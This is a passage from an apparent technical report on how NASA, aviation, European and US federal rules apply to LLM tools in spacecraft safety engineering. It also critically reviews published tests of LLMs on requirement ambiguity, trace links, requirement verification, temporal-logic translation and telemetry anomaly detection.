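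SWE-136 has the same wording in revisions C and D of the rulebook. *Software Tool Accreditation*, NASA's guidance for revision C, says the rule is aimed at tools that directly affect the software, such as compilers, debuggers and code generators. Projects need not formally accredit indirect tools, such as a defect database, which they can validate by using them. Whoever is best placed to judge a tool accredits it, usually the software technical authority.

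The project first lists its tools and checks whether each has a current accreditation that fits the task. For each tool without one, the team defines what the tool must do, how to test it and what counts as agreement with the expected results. It informs the software technical authority and the field centre's assurance staff, runs the tests, keeps the results under configuration control, and has peers inspect them before it accepts the tool.

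An LLM that drafts trace matrices doesn't fit neatly into either group. It would be a mistake for a project to call it indirect and claim to have validated it by use, even though it changes no code. Nobody looks for a trace link that the LLM failed to propose, as they eventually would for a record missing from a defect database, so months of satisfied users are weak evidence that it works.

The same guidance gives assurance staff a better way to decide how much effort to spend on a tool with safety implications, which is to assess how likely a wrong output is and how severe its effect would be. A tool that could lose the link between SW-47 and the fire hazard would get a good deal of attention. A project seeks relief from SWE-136 through the usual matrix, NASA's *Table 2. Requirements Mapping Matrix*.

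### Code that a machine wrote

A separate binding requirement, SWE-146, covers automatically generated source code. The project manager has to define:

- how the team will verify and validate the generator;
- how it will control versions of the generator, its input, its output and any later changes to that output;
- where the project may use generated code, and within what limits;
- how it will compare actual use with planned use;
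- how people may change the code by hand.

The team must also verify and validate the generated code itself. NASA's history of the requirement shows that, since revision C, teams have had to do this using the same standards and processes as for hand-written code.

SWE-146 first appeared in revision B, when a code generator was typically a program that turned an engineer's diagram into code by fixed rules. Its plain wording also covers LLMs, and most of it applies to them easily. However, keeping an LLM's prompt is less useful than keeping the input to an older generator, because an LLM may write different code from the same prompt. The project therefore has to keep the code it tested.

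Verifying code generators was hard even before LLMs. In *Extending Source Code Generators for Evidence-based Software Certification*, Denney and Fischer called it infeasible to assure realistic generators to the same level as the code they produce, as was traditionally required. They proposed extending generators so that certification could rest on evidence about the code rather than assurance of the generator. NASA's coding guidance similarly requires projects to check code generated by Simulink and MATLAB, even though its projects have tested both engineering packages extensively. If code from these tools must be checked, code from an LLM should be too.

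### What aviation does with an unchecked tool

Civil aviation has a clearer rule about when a tool needs formal approval. DO-178C is the standard that regulators accept for airborne software, and DO-330 is its companion on tools. Neither binds a space project unless the contract or customer requires it. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard calls for and nobody verifies the tool's output as the standard would otherwise require.

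NASA's guidance on SWE-136 sorts tools mainly by type. The aviation rule depends on how people use a tool's output, which suits LLMs much better because the same LLM can be used in ways that are harmless or seriously risky.

How much qualification a tool needs depends on the damage it could do and on how critical the software is. There are five tool qualification levels, and level 1 is the strictest.

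| What could go wrong | Level for the most critical software | Level for the least critical software that needs qualified tools |
|---|---|---|
| The tool inserts an error into the airborne software | 1 | 4 |
| The tool misses an error, and the team has also used its output to drop some other check or development step | 4 | 5 |
| The tool misses an error | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, the developer builds the tool about as rigorously as the flight software. At level 5, the user defines what the tool has to do on the project and shows that it does so, without needing to know how the vendor built it.

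Suppose the software around the valve has 400 requirements and 60 hazard causes, and an LLM drafts a matrix with 900 trace links. (These numbers are invented too.) Two engineers read the items at both ends of every link, which should expose the false links but can't expose missing ones. If the LLM left out the link from SW-47 to the fire hazard, the matrix would have no row for it, and the engineers could check every row without finding the problem. They therefore also have to search the requirements for everything that bears on each of the 60 hazard causes, and look for missing links to tests and parent requirements in the same way.

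If they do both, they have verified the output. The LLM is then a drafting aid that needs no qualification, just as a word processor needs none. The project also saves less time than hoped, because the second search involves much of the same work as building the matrix by hand.

Now suppose the engineers are busy, so they check a random 90 of the 900 links, find no errors and sign. At the usual 95 percent confidence, that result is compatible with an error rate of about 3 percent, or nearly 30 false links in the whole matrix. Checking existing links also gives no information about missing ones. The project is now relying on the LLM, so by aviation's logic the tool needs qualification. The matrix isn't part of the flight software, so the tool can't insert an error there directly, but it is at level 5 because it can fail to reveal a gap.

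If the project then uses the matrix to decide which requirements it may close by analysis and which need a test, it is dropping tests based on the tool's output. For the most critical software, that raises the tool to level 4. At that level, the project would need evidence of how the tool was specified and verified during development, which the vendor of a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to have in that form.

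Even level 5 would be difficult, because the user has to state what the tool must do, and no test on a sample can prove that it "finds every link to a hazard". A user could test whether it "finds at least 98 percent of links to hazards", but somebody would then have to sign to accept that it may miss up to 2 percent of them.

### Europe and the US Department of Defense

European projects have a similar rule for code generators. Under ECSS-Q-ST-80, the standard for software product assurance, a supplier that wants to use a generator to skip verification or validation of the generated code must verify and validate the generator to at least the level the code would have needed. The standard binds a supplier through its contract, and the customer must agree to any departure. The clause doesn't cover a trace matrix, which isn't code, but a customer could ask for the same condition when agreeing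 to the supplier's tools.

ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024) covers AI in the product. It gives guidelines for creating reliable machine learning functions and for verifying and validating them, from choosing the data to training and testing the model. It places these functions within a "safety cage" architecture, which typically means that conventional software monitors the model's output and takes over if the output leaves a safe range, as with the check on the steepness of a landing site. The handbook sets no requirements of its own, so a supplier needs no waiver to depart from it.

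There is no obvious equivalent of a safety cage for text. Conventional software can stop a thruster from firing for more than three seconds because it can measure the firing time. If a summary wrongly applies a 500-millisecond limit to a valve, the number still comes from a real requirement, so software would need to understand the sentence to detect the error. A project can still apply the ECSS handbook's guidance on selecting data and testing models to a document tool, but it would need a person to check the text in place of a safety cage.

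The US Department of Defense (DoD) has published guidance on AI tools that complete or generate code. DoD recommends validating the code and sets out where teams should and shouldn't use the tools, taking AI agents into account. The guidance applies across the department, so it covers the Space Force, but it isn't specific to space. It is described as current leading practice, not as a requirement.

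### The White House memorandum on high-impact AI

All of these texts come from engineers or assurance specialists. As a federal agency, NASA must also follow the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In April 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which binds agencies. It distinguishes AI uses by whether they are "high-impact", not by whether the AI is part of a product or used as a tool.

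IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* explains that a use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that the minimum practices for such uses include testing before deployment, continued monitoring, human oversight and public accountability. It also reports that agencies had 365 days from the memo's issue to document compliance, a deadline that passed in April 2026. Agencies must pause or stop high-impact uses that don't comply, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

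Whether AI use in the valve's paperwork counts as high-impact depends on what the reviewers have read. Suppose an LLM writes the one-line entry on the valve waiver for the agency's flight readiness review. If the technical authorities have read the forty-page package and judged the waiver on that, the AI's line is a convenience. If the people at the review have only the line, the AI's output could well be a principal basis for a decision about the crew's safety. The same sentence from the same tool could be high-impact at one review and not at another, so someone at NASA has to recognize which case applies.

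The agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the requirements but must release the waiver publicly, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Hunton adds that the agency must publish a justification. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", responsible for promoting AI across their agency as well as managing its risks.

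The Chief AI Officer is therefore responsible for both promoting AI use and waiving its safeguards. The Columbia board objected to a similar arrangement in the shuttle programme. Unlike the shuttle programme's waivers, the officer's waivers are published, which provides a check. They also apply only to the memo's requirements, not to NPR 7150.2, which still requires the technical authorities to sign.

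In a September 2024 compliance plan under an earlier memo, NASA (2024) gave an agency-wide AI board the job of reviewing assessments of AI that affects safety or rights, along with the procedures for waivers. M-25-21 has since merged those two categories into one, so the plan is better evidence of how NASA organised the reviews than of what it must review now. Agencies owed new plans by the end of September 2025. FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, found about 20 at the time, but could find neither a plan nor a strategy for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies.

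Agencies also have to publish an inventory of their AI uses. FedScoop reports that NASA listed 425 in the 2025 inventory, a rise of about 2,260 percent, which implies about 18 the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said the growth across government probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and she also pointed to NASA.

The inventory is still a poor guide to AI use in engineering offices. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies certify that certain common uses of off-the-shelf commercial products exist, without listing each one, unless a use is high-impact. An engineer's use of a bought-in chatbot to summarise requirements may therefore not be among the 425. M-25-21 also exempts AI that is part of a national security system, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise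 Governance Strategy*. That could exempt some military space systems.

### The media directive

NASA's *Policy on Use of Authentic, Human-created and Artificial Intelligence-Generated Media* (2025) is a binding interim directive for employees, contractors and partners. It covers external material and scientific and technical information, the agency's term for its formal technical publications, rather than engineering documents in general. AI-generated media must carry a label, a permanent watermark and embedded data that identify it as artificial, and a subject matter expert must review it for accuracy. An expert who generated the content may be its only reviewer. The Chief AI Officer enforces the directive and keeps the list of approved tools. The head of communications can approve an exception for AI-made media that includes NASA's logos, but there is no general waiver.

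"Media" here means images, audio and video, along with their captions. NASA excludes text-only documents, including technical documentation, and internal material it hasn't cleared for release. An AI-drawn diagram of the valve would therefore need a label in a published conference paper, but an AI-written summary of the valve's cold test wouldn't need one in the package for the flight readiness review.

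AI that sharpens or enlarges a photograph can add detail that was never there, such as extra rocks in a landscape, which is NASA's example. The directive requires an expert to review such enhancements before release. It doesn't require this review for photographs that stay internal, but the precaution would be worth having there too. Engineers also inspect hardware from photographs, and AI could invent a crack in a seal or smooth over a real one, which would be a more serious error than adding rocks.

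The directive took effect on 15 September 2025 and was set to expire one year later, so a project that still cites it should check what, if anything, has replaced it. For text, the directive refers staff to the Chief AI Officer's separate guidance on generative AI, which NASA keeps on an internal site.

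## Tests of AI on requirements and on links between documents

NASA advises testing an AI tool on examples that engineers have already checked. Several research teams have built such examples for space requirements. Most of the LLMs they tested came out in 2024 or 2025, and vendors have released newer ones since, so the scores don't measure what current models can do. A newer model may well score higher, but a project that wants to claim this has to run the test again. Several of the problems below come from the tests themselves and would remain with any model.

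### Ambiguous requirements for an invented spacecraft

At an aerospace conference in Montana in March 2026, researchers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) presented a system that checks requirement documents. In *Automated Extraction and Cross-Document Analysis of Aerospace Project Requirements Using LLMs*, Ben Slimene, Roa Garzon and colleagues (2026) tested it on 225 ECSS-style requirements for an invented mission. The requirements were in a system-level document and five subsystem documents, covering communications, thermal control, power, software and electrical systems. Real requirements usually belong to a company and often fall under export controls, so the team could not have sent them to outside LLMs or published them.

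The team first tried to let an LLM do everything: read whole documents, follow the links between them and judge the text. The prompts became too long, and the LLM made up more as they grew and covered more documents. Retrieval-augmented generation did not solve this, because the search still missed context from other documents. Ben Slimene and colleagues therefore gave most of the work to ordinary software:

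1. Software takes a small sample from each PDF, including its table of contents and anything that looks like a requirement number.
2. An LLM reads the sample and writes search patterns that describe what a requirement looks like in that document. The patterns then stay fixed.
3. Ordinary software applies the patterns to the full documents and stores each requirement in a database, along with any parent requirement that it cites.
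4. Ordinary software looks for duplicate numbers, requirements that cite no parent or a non-existent one, and system requirements that nothing below them cites.
5. An LLM judges whether each requirement is ambiguous and whether anyone could test it. Separate software looks for requirements that mean the same thing in different words.
6. A person accepts, edits or dismisses each finding.

The ordinary software stored 218 of the 225 requirements correctly, an error rate of 3 percent, and found all four duplicate numbers. It linked the requirements to the parents they cited, except for two that it had split incorrectly when reading the PDF. But it only followed links already in the documents, so if VLV-08 cited the wrong parent, and that parent existed, the software would record the link as valid. The seven lost requirements are a more serious problem than a 3 percent error rate would usually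 be, because no later step can check a requirement that never reached the database.

The LLM's judgements were weaker. Under the team's rules, a requirement is ambiguous if a reader can't tell what would meet it, for example because a number is missing or a term is vague. VLV-08 would pass because it gives a time limit and a temperature range. SYS-12 probably would not, because it doesn't define which pressure reading "indicates a leak".

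Five models received the same instructions: DeepSeek v3.1, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 235B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Three measures describe how such a model performs:

- **Recall** is the share of the truly ambiguous requirements that the model flags. Every miss lowers it.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's flags that are right. Every false alarm lowers it.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of unambiguous requirements that the model correctly leaves alone. Guessing by coin toss gives about 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

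The leading models had a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.80, and Llama's was in the mid-0.60s. DeepSeek missed 15 ambiguous requirements and raised 31 false alarms, while Llama missed 60 and raised only 5. These counts and the published scores imply that roughly 90 of the 225 requirements were ambiguous. On that estimate, DeepSeek caught 75 of them, and about seven in ten of its flags were right. Llama caught only 30, but more than eight in ten of its flags were right, so an engineer who looked only at the flags would think it was the better tool.

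The models did worst on the system-level and thermal documents, where requirements use broad wording, combine several conditions and depend on the surrounding text. They did best on power and electrical requirements, which mostly contain clear numbers and units. Results for testability were similar, with thermal requirements again the hardest. This is a problem for a safety tool because broad system-level requirements such as SYS-12 determine what all the requirements below them must achieve.

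Ben Slimene and colleagues conclude that the models are good enough to help reviewers decide what to look at first, but not to accept requirements without a reviewer. They prefer a model that flags too much while engineers are still drafting, and one that flags more cautiously once the documents are stable.

According to the abstract, the LLM also assesses conflicts between requirements, but the published scores cover only ambiguity and testability. The LLM assessed each requirement from its own text and, at most, its parent's, so it was unlikely to detect a conflict between, for example, a thermal requirement to keep a heater on and a power requirement to switch it off.

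### What 75 percent is worth when errors are rare

Conflicts should be much rarer than ambiguous wording, which changes how useful a given score is. Suppose a project has 1,000 pairs of requirements, of which 40 truly conflict, and a model correctly classifies 75 percent of the pairs that conflict and 75 percent of those that don't.

| | Model flags a conflict | Model flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
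| The pair conflicts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| The pair does not conflict | 240 | 720 | 960 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Recall and balanced accuracy are both 75 percent, but precision is only 11 percent, so about one flag in nine is a real conflict. If 400 of the 1,000 pairs conflicted, the same model would find 300 of them and raise 150 false alarms, for a precision of 67 percent. The DLR scores for ambiguity are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a conflict checker would raise, even if the LLM were equally good at both tasks.

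Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even less informative here. A program that always answers "no conflict" would be right 96 percent of the time without finding any conflicts, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50 percent.

The 240 false alarms mostly waste time. At five minutes a pair, the 270 flags take about 22 hours to check, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 pairs. The ten missed conflicts are a bigger problem, because they are among the 730 pairs that the model didn't flag. To be sure of finding them, the reviewer would have to read all 730, and the model would then save no time. Reading a random tenth of them would take only about six hours, but there is about a one-in-three chance that the sample would contain none of the ten.

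A reader can identify a false alarm by comparing the two requirements the tool flagged, but nothing prompts anyone to look at a conflict the tool missed. Similarly, someone checking the rows of a trace matrix would not notice that the link from SW-47 to the fire hazard is missing.

A project can measure precision as it goes by counting the flags that reviewers reject. To measure recall, it needs a complete list of the right answers, which normally means somebody has already done the job by hand.

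Real projects have far more than 1,000 pairs of requirements. The 400 requirements of the invented valve software form 79,800 pairs, and a model with the same error rate would raise nearly 20,000 false alarms. A practical tool would first discard pairs whose wording has little in common. This makes the work manageable, but it could also discard conflicting requirements that share very few words, and the LLM would never check them.

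### Trace links for a NASA instrument

The most detailed test of trace links used CM1, a dataset from a NASA scientific instrument. It contains 22 high-level requirements and 53 descriptions of parts of the design. Of the 1,166 possible pairs, 45 are true links, which makes them about as rare as the conflicts in the example. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) asked eight LLMs to answer yes or no for each pair. The models, tested between February and May 2025, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

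The wording of the prompt greatly affected the results. When the prompt asked only whether two texts were linked, GPT-4o mini tended to answer yes for anything related. Adding the word "directly" to a prompt that asked whether the design element fulfils the requirement raised precision from 0.38 to 0.49 and left recall at 0.56. With a later version that also included "directly", Llama 3.1 8B answered no for almost every pair, and its recall was 0.06. A project that switches models should therefore test its prompts again, even if the new model is better overall.

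The table compares several methods on the part of CM1 that the team had set aside for testing. The TraceLLM rows use GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by shared words, without an LLM | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| A prompt from an earlier study | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| A method that discards dissimilar pairs before asking an LLM | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| TraceLLM, no solved examples in the prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 |
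| TraceLLM, two random examples | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| TraceLLM, two deliberately different examples | 0.40 | 0.82 |

With the prompt from the earlier study, the model found every true link, but it also marked roughly two-thirds of all the pairs as linked. The last row gives the main result, a recall of 0.82 on the test part, which held 40 percent of the data, or about 18 true links. The model found about 15 of these and missed three, and it also proposed about 22 false links. Its balanced accuracy works out at almost 0.9, higher than any model in the DLR study, although most of the links it proposed were wrong.

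The recall of 0.82 is probably also too optimistic. Alturayeif and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the solved examples, each with two, four and six examples. Recall was 0.82 for one of these twelve combinations, which used two deliberately different examples, and between 0.44 and 0.66 for the other eleven. With four deliberately different examples, it was 0.57. The figures in this comparison are identical to those in the final results, so the team appears to have chosen the best combination on the same links it used for the final score. A method chosen this way will usually do worse on new links.

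The TraceLLM paper presents its method as a way to suggest links for people to check, and reasonably concludes that it is not good enough for fully automated tracing. Running the method again would be cheap, since thirty runs with GPT-4o mini cost less than six dollars. The main expense in a new test would be preparing the list of correct links.

The CM1 test also covers only links between a requirement and the part of the design that fulfils it. Finding the link from SW-47 to the fire hazard requires knowing what happens if the software is late. A good score on CM1 wouldn't show that a model can find links of that kind.

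Another approach is to record links while building the design instead of recovering them later. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an engineer writes the requirements in a strict form. AI agents then generate the design models and record which requirement each element came from. The main example was an autonomous underwater vehicle. In a study with six participants, the method cut development time by a factor of 10 to 15.

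Using several agents instead of one reliably produced more models in a valid format. Whether the models' meaning also became more accurate depended on the LLM. If requirement VLV-08 changed from 250 to 200 milliseconds, these links would help engineers find the affected elements. They wouldn't show that the elements meet the requirement, because the same AI system produced both the links and the elements.

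### Checking requirements against a design model

A design model is a structured description of a system's parts, what each does and how they connect. In *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025) tested whether an LLM could decide if such a model meets a requirement. They used early models of a crewed Moon base and the Hubble Space Telescope, with 76 requirements they had labelled by hand. The European Space Agency partly funded the work.

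For each requirement, the software finds the most relevant component in the design model, collects its neighbours and writes the connections out as text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by the standards of 2025, then reasons about the text and outputs yes or no on whether the design meets the requirement. The design met 20 of the 40 requirements in the test set. Without further help, Llama output yes for about 19 of those 20, but also for about 15 of the 20 unmet ones.

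Darm and colleagues tried to make the model more cautious by changing its internal activations, the numbers an LLM computes to produce each word. They worked on attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier words. For each head, they calculated the difference between its average activations on examples with and without the behaviour they wanted. They then added a multiple of this difference to the head's output while the model answered new questions. A larger multiple made the model less likely to answer yes. The most useful single head was number 24 in layer 14.

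| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | Recall | Met requirements accepted, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.56 | 0.97 | About 19 |
| Trained further on examples | 0.72 | 0.65 | 13 |
| One head steered, single answer | 0.93 | 0.25 | 5 |
| One head steered, majority of six answers | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1 or 2 |
| Three heads steered, majority of six answers | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1 or none |

Darm and colleagues emphasise the perfect precision in the last two rows. They argue that precision matters most in this task because a wrong yes could let an unmet requirement through, while an engineer can recheck a wrong no. The priority is right, but a model that returns yes for only one or two of 40 requirements leaves the engineer with nearly all the work. One or two correct yes answers are also very weak evidence that the next one will be right.

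In this test, precision matters most for safety, because a yes from the model means that all is well and the dangerous error is a wrong yes. In the search for conflicts or trace links, recall matters most. A yes in the DLR test was a warning, so the dangerous error was a missed warning. A supplier who advertises "99 percent precision" therefore tells the buyer little unless both know which answer the figure refers to.

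Even a correct "yes" would cover only part of the valve's verification. A design model could show that the valve has a spring and shuts without power, which is the kind of evidence VLV-10 needs, but not that the valve shuts within 250 milliseconds at −40 °C with a stiff seal.

### Drafting new requirements and reusing old ones

Small companies that supply part of a mission have to find out which of the customer's many requirements apply to them. *From Domain Documents to Requirements* (Arora, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval-based system for this, built with Starbound Space Solutions, a small space company whose co-founder co-wrote the paper. The team tried it on a real user guide for a rideshare programme, in which small satellites share a rocket with a larger one, and on more than 50 ECSS documents.

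An LLM sorted the passages of the guide into seven categories, such as payload, launch vehicle and orbit. The system used the share of passages in each category to select 17 ECSS documents with a similar focus. For a question about payload design, it then retrieved the ten most relevant passages from the guide and the twenty most relevant from the standards. One passage contained a rule that payloads must have no natural frequency below 40 hertz. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each drafted requirements from the retrieved passages.

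An expert found that the 17 documents included every one an expert would have chosen by hand, along with some that were only marginally relevant. This is encouraging for recall of whole documents. For the passages and drafts, the team reports only a light review and no precision or recall. The claim that the system would save substantial effort also rests on judgement, since nobody timed the work with and without it.

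The sorting step shows how such a review can overlook a gap. In the team's example, the LLM put 291 of 487 passages under "platform" and none under "operability and autonomy". The expert confirmed that the largest categories matched the guide's main subjects, but a few passages about operability could still have ended up under "platform", where a later search for operability rules might miss them.

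Arora and colleagues acknowledge that success is hard to measure when no agreed set of correct requirements exists and expert time is expensive. Their suggestions include using LLMs as judges. This could help to compare two versions of a tool, but a judge that works from the same retrieved passages as the tool would have the same gaps.

An organisation with many past projects may prefer to reuse requirements it has already written. Luo, Wang and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Control Engineering used an LLM to gather scattered material from six aerospace projects into 1,624 reusable components (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Reusable Requirements Management in Aerospace Software*). Senior engineers rated 67 percent of a sample as high-quality. The best of twelve search set-ups returned more than 80 percent of the relevant components among the first ten results (Recall@10).

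Senior engineers' judgement is better evidence than an automatic score, and the material came from real projects. But a third of the sampled components fell short of high quality, so an engineer still has to read each one before reusing it. A well-written component can also be wrong for the new mission. VLV-08, for example, is well written but would be useless for a valve that has to work at −60 °C.

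### Translating requirements into logic

Engineers can check an AI's answer more strictly if it comes in a form that a program can process. One such form is linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until". Once an engineer has written a requirement in this notation, a tool can check automatically whether the software's behaviour satisfies it. Few people understand both spacecraft control and logic well enough to write the formulas by hand.

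In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on 79 real requirements for software that helps a satellite find the Sun when it has lost its orientation. In one of these requirements, which illustrates what can go wrong, the computer must immediately switch to the star tracker if the signal from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds while the satellite is in inertial navigation mode.

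A correct formula requires the star tracker to be on whenever the mode is inertial navigation, the signal is absent and its timer exceeds 12.8 seconds. An existing translation tool produced a formula that left out the 12.8 seconds and required the star tracker to come on only "eventually", so software that waited an hour before switching it on would satisfy the formula.

Ma and colleagues' method, AeroReq2LTL, translates requirements into logic in steps. A dictionary links phrases in the requirements to software variables, such as "sunlight" to *flagSP*. The LLM then rewrites each requirement in a template with fields for the operating mode, condition, timing and action. Fixed rules, without an LLM, convert the completed template into logic. The team built the first version of the dictionary from eight earlier software packages, and aerospace engineers reviewed the entries.

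Experts judged that 76 of the 79 requirements could be expressed in temporal logic. With GPT-4o, the methods translated this many correctly:

| Method | Correct, of 76 |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 27 |
| Best existing tool | 46 |
| AeroReq2LTL without the templates | 41 |
| AeroReq2LTL without the dictionary | 53 |
| AeroReq2LTL | 67 |

The full method got nine requirements wrong. It also produced formulas for all three statements that should not have had one. It did nearly as well with DeepSeek-V3, getting 64 right. With the much older GPT-3.5 it got 59 right, still more than GPT-4o did with the best existing tool. In this test, the dictionary and templates made more difference than the choice of model. This is a reason for projects not to rely on a better LLM to make up for a missing list of variables.

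Ma and colleagues then ran TRACE, a verification tool that checks recorded runs of the software against the formulas. It verified 63 of the 67 formulas that experts had already judged correct. This shows that TRACE can use correct formulas, but not whether it would have exposed the nine wrong ones.

TRACE might well miss an error in translating a requirement into a formula, because it compares the software with the formula and not the formula with the English sentence. A formula with "eventually" where the requirement has "immediately" is easier to satisfy, so the software could pass the check and the result could look like verification evidence. Somebody who understands the requirement still has to read the formula. The templates help because an engineer can read them without knowing the notation.

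The paper itself contains an example of how easily a condition can be reversed. One requirement applies after the satellite's rotation has stayed below 0.15 degrees per second for 44.8 seconds. The text translates this as a counter above 44.8. An illustration has the counter at or below 44.8, and a formal tool would accept either version.

### What the tests leave out

These sets are too small to support the claims a safety case would need. If a model finds 15 of 18 true links, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall on similar links is about 60 to 95 percent. To support a claim that a tool finds at least 98 percent of the links to hazards, the tool would have to find every link in a test with about 150 true links. CM1 has only 45, so even a perfect score on it could not support that claim.

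A model may also have been trained on the test data. Researchers have used CM1 for about twenty years, so an LLM's public training text may include it, perhaps with the answers. The LLM could then do better on CM1 than on a project's private documents. Alturayeif and colleagues carefully separated the links they used for designing prompts from those they used for testing, but they don't discuss whether the models had been trained on the data. The invented DLR documents were new when the team ran its test. However, the team chose invented documents partly so that it could share them, and later models may be trained on them once they are public.

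The correct answers are open to dispute too. For the DLR set, one human expert and GPT-5 labelled each requirement separately, then the team settled the disagreements. GPT-5 worked from the same written rules as the models in the test, so a model may have gained points by reading the rules as GPT-5 does. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement between the models' labels and the settled answers was about 0.7 to 0.8 for the communications document, but only 0.4 to 0.5 for the system and software documents. Some of the models' errors there may be defensible readings of an unclear sentence. For CM1, people identified the true links. If they overlooked one and an LLM proposed it, the LLM's correct answer would count as a false alarm.

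None of these tests measures what a summary leaves out, although summarising is one of the most common uses of an LLM and the Columbia slide showed the harm a badly ordered summary can do. Checking each sentence of a summary against the source measures something like precision, and the line "valve closing time, 12 milliseconds over, system requirement still met" would get full marks. A test of recall would start from a list of facts that the decision depends on. For the waiver, these would include that the cold data come from one unit, that the flight unit's seal is from another batch, and that the reserve has shrunk to 18 milliseconds. The score would be the share of those facts that appear in the summary, perhaps with a deduction for leaving one until the end.

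Such a test is easy to run but takes a lot of work to prepare, because engineers have to agree on the essential facts before they see any summary. They may fail to agree. For example, the supplier might see no reason to list the seal's batch number, while the safety engineer might refuse to sign without it.

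## Trials of AI in investigating spacecraft anomalies

Researchers can test fairly well whether AI notices odd telemetry (the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground), but much less well whether it explains the cause correctly. Engineers may never learn the true cause of a fault in flight, because nobody can open the spacecraft to inspect it. The review board for Mars Polar Lander, for example, identified a most likely cause for the loss but could never confirm it. Tests on trace links avoid this problem because engineers can first work out the right answers by hand.

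An investigation usually has six steps, although real ones go back and forth between them. Job titles vary.

| Step | What happens | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A reading or a behaviour looks wrong | Flight controllers judge whether the alarm is real |
| Gather data | Engineers collect telemetry, recent commands and old reports | The lead investigator |
| List possible causes | Engineers work backwards from the symptom | Subsystem experts |
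| Test each cause | Engineers compare it with the evidence or run a new test | Subsystem experts; the flight team must agree to tests on the spacecraft |
| Choose a corrective action | The team repairs, works around or accepts the fault | The flight director or project manager, with the technical authorities where safety is involved |
| Close the report | Someone records the cause and the action | The people who sign |

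Developers have tried AI on most of these steps. None of the ground tools described here takes over a decision in the right-hand column.

### Detecting unusual telemetry

Control centres have long used ordinary software that raises an alarm when a reading passes a fixed limit, but it misses faults that stay inside the limits, such as a sensor that freezes at a plausible value. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could catch such faults. The researchers ran 2,000-second simulations of a satellite and introduced a fault for the last 500 seconds in a star sensor or a gyroscope, which help the satellite control its orientation. The sensor's readings froze, jumped by a fixed amount or slowly drifted. Because the researchers had introduced the faults, they knew exactly which readings were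 bad.

The two LLMs, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, had no special training on the satellite. Asking them to point out bad readings directly worked less well than having them predict the next readings and using software to flag any large difference from the real ones. The table gives the prediction method's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GCAD is a machine-learning method that learns from normal telemetry and does not use an LLM. The last row is the calculated score for a program that flags every reading, which is 0.67 because half the test readings were bad.

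| Method | One signal | Many signals, fault in a backup sensor | Many signals, fault in a sensor that steers the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GCAD | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When given many signals, both LLMs scored below a program that flags everything, and they correctly classified whole stretches of telemetry as normal or abnormal 41 to 57 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Their most common error was mistaking normal fluctuations in healthy sensors for faults. GCAD found none of the frozen readings when it had only one signal to work with.

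Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3 on a real fault from July 2022, when a gyroscope failure led to structural damage on a satellite. The model raised an alarm promptly when the fault began, 1,000 seconds into the recording, but it had already raised two false alarms. At that rate, one satellite would produce more than 170 false alarms a day. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed both false alarms. Retrieving a similar stretch of normal telemetry and adding it to the prompt produced a single false alarm that lasted over four minutes. A test on one recording isn't enough to establish which prompt would work best on another fault.

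*PHOENIX* (2026), a proposal for satellites that recover from faults by themselves, cites these results and concludes that training LLMs further on spacecraft data is the only path to reliable performance. The results don't support that conclusion, because Liu and colleagues didn't test further training and a method without an LLM scored best on many signals. A control centre could instead use GCAD for numerical data and keep the LLM for documents. Readers can test either idea on other data with the labelled telemetry in the OPS-SAT benchmark, which *SatMend* (2026) describes as a basis for evaluating anomaly detection on satellites.

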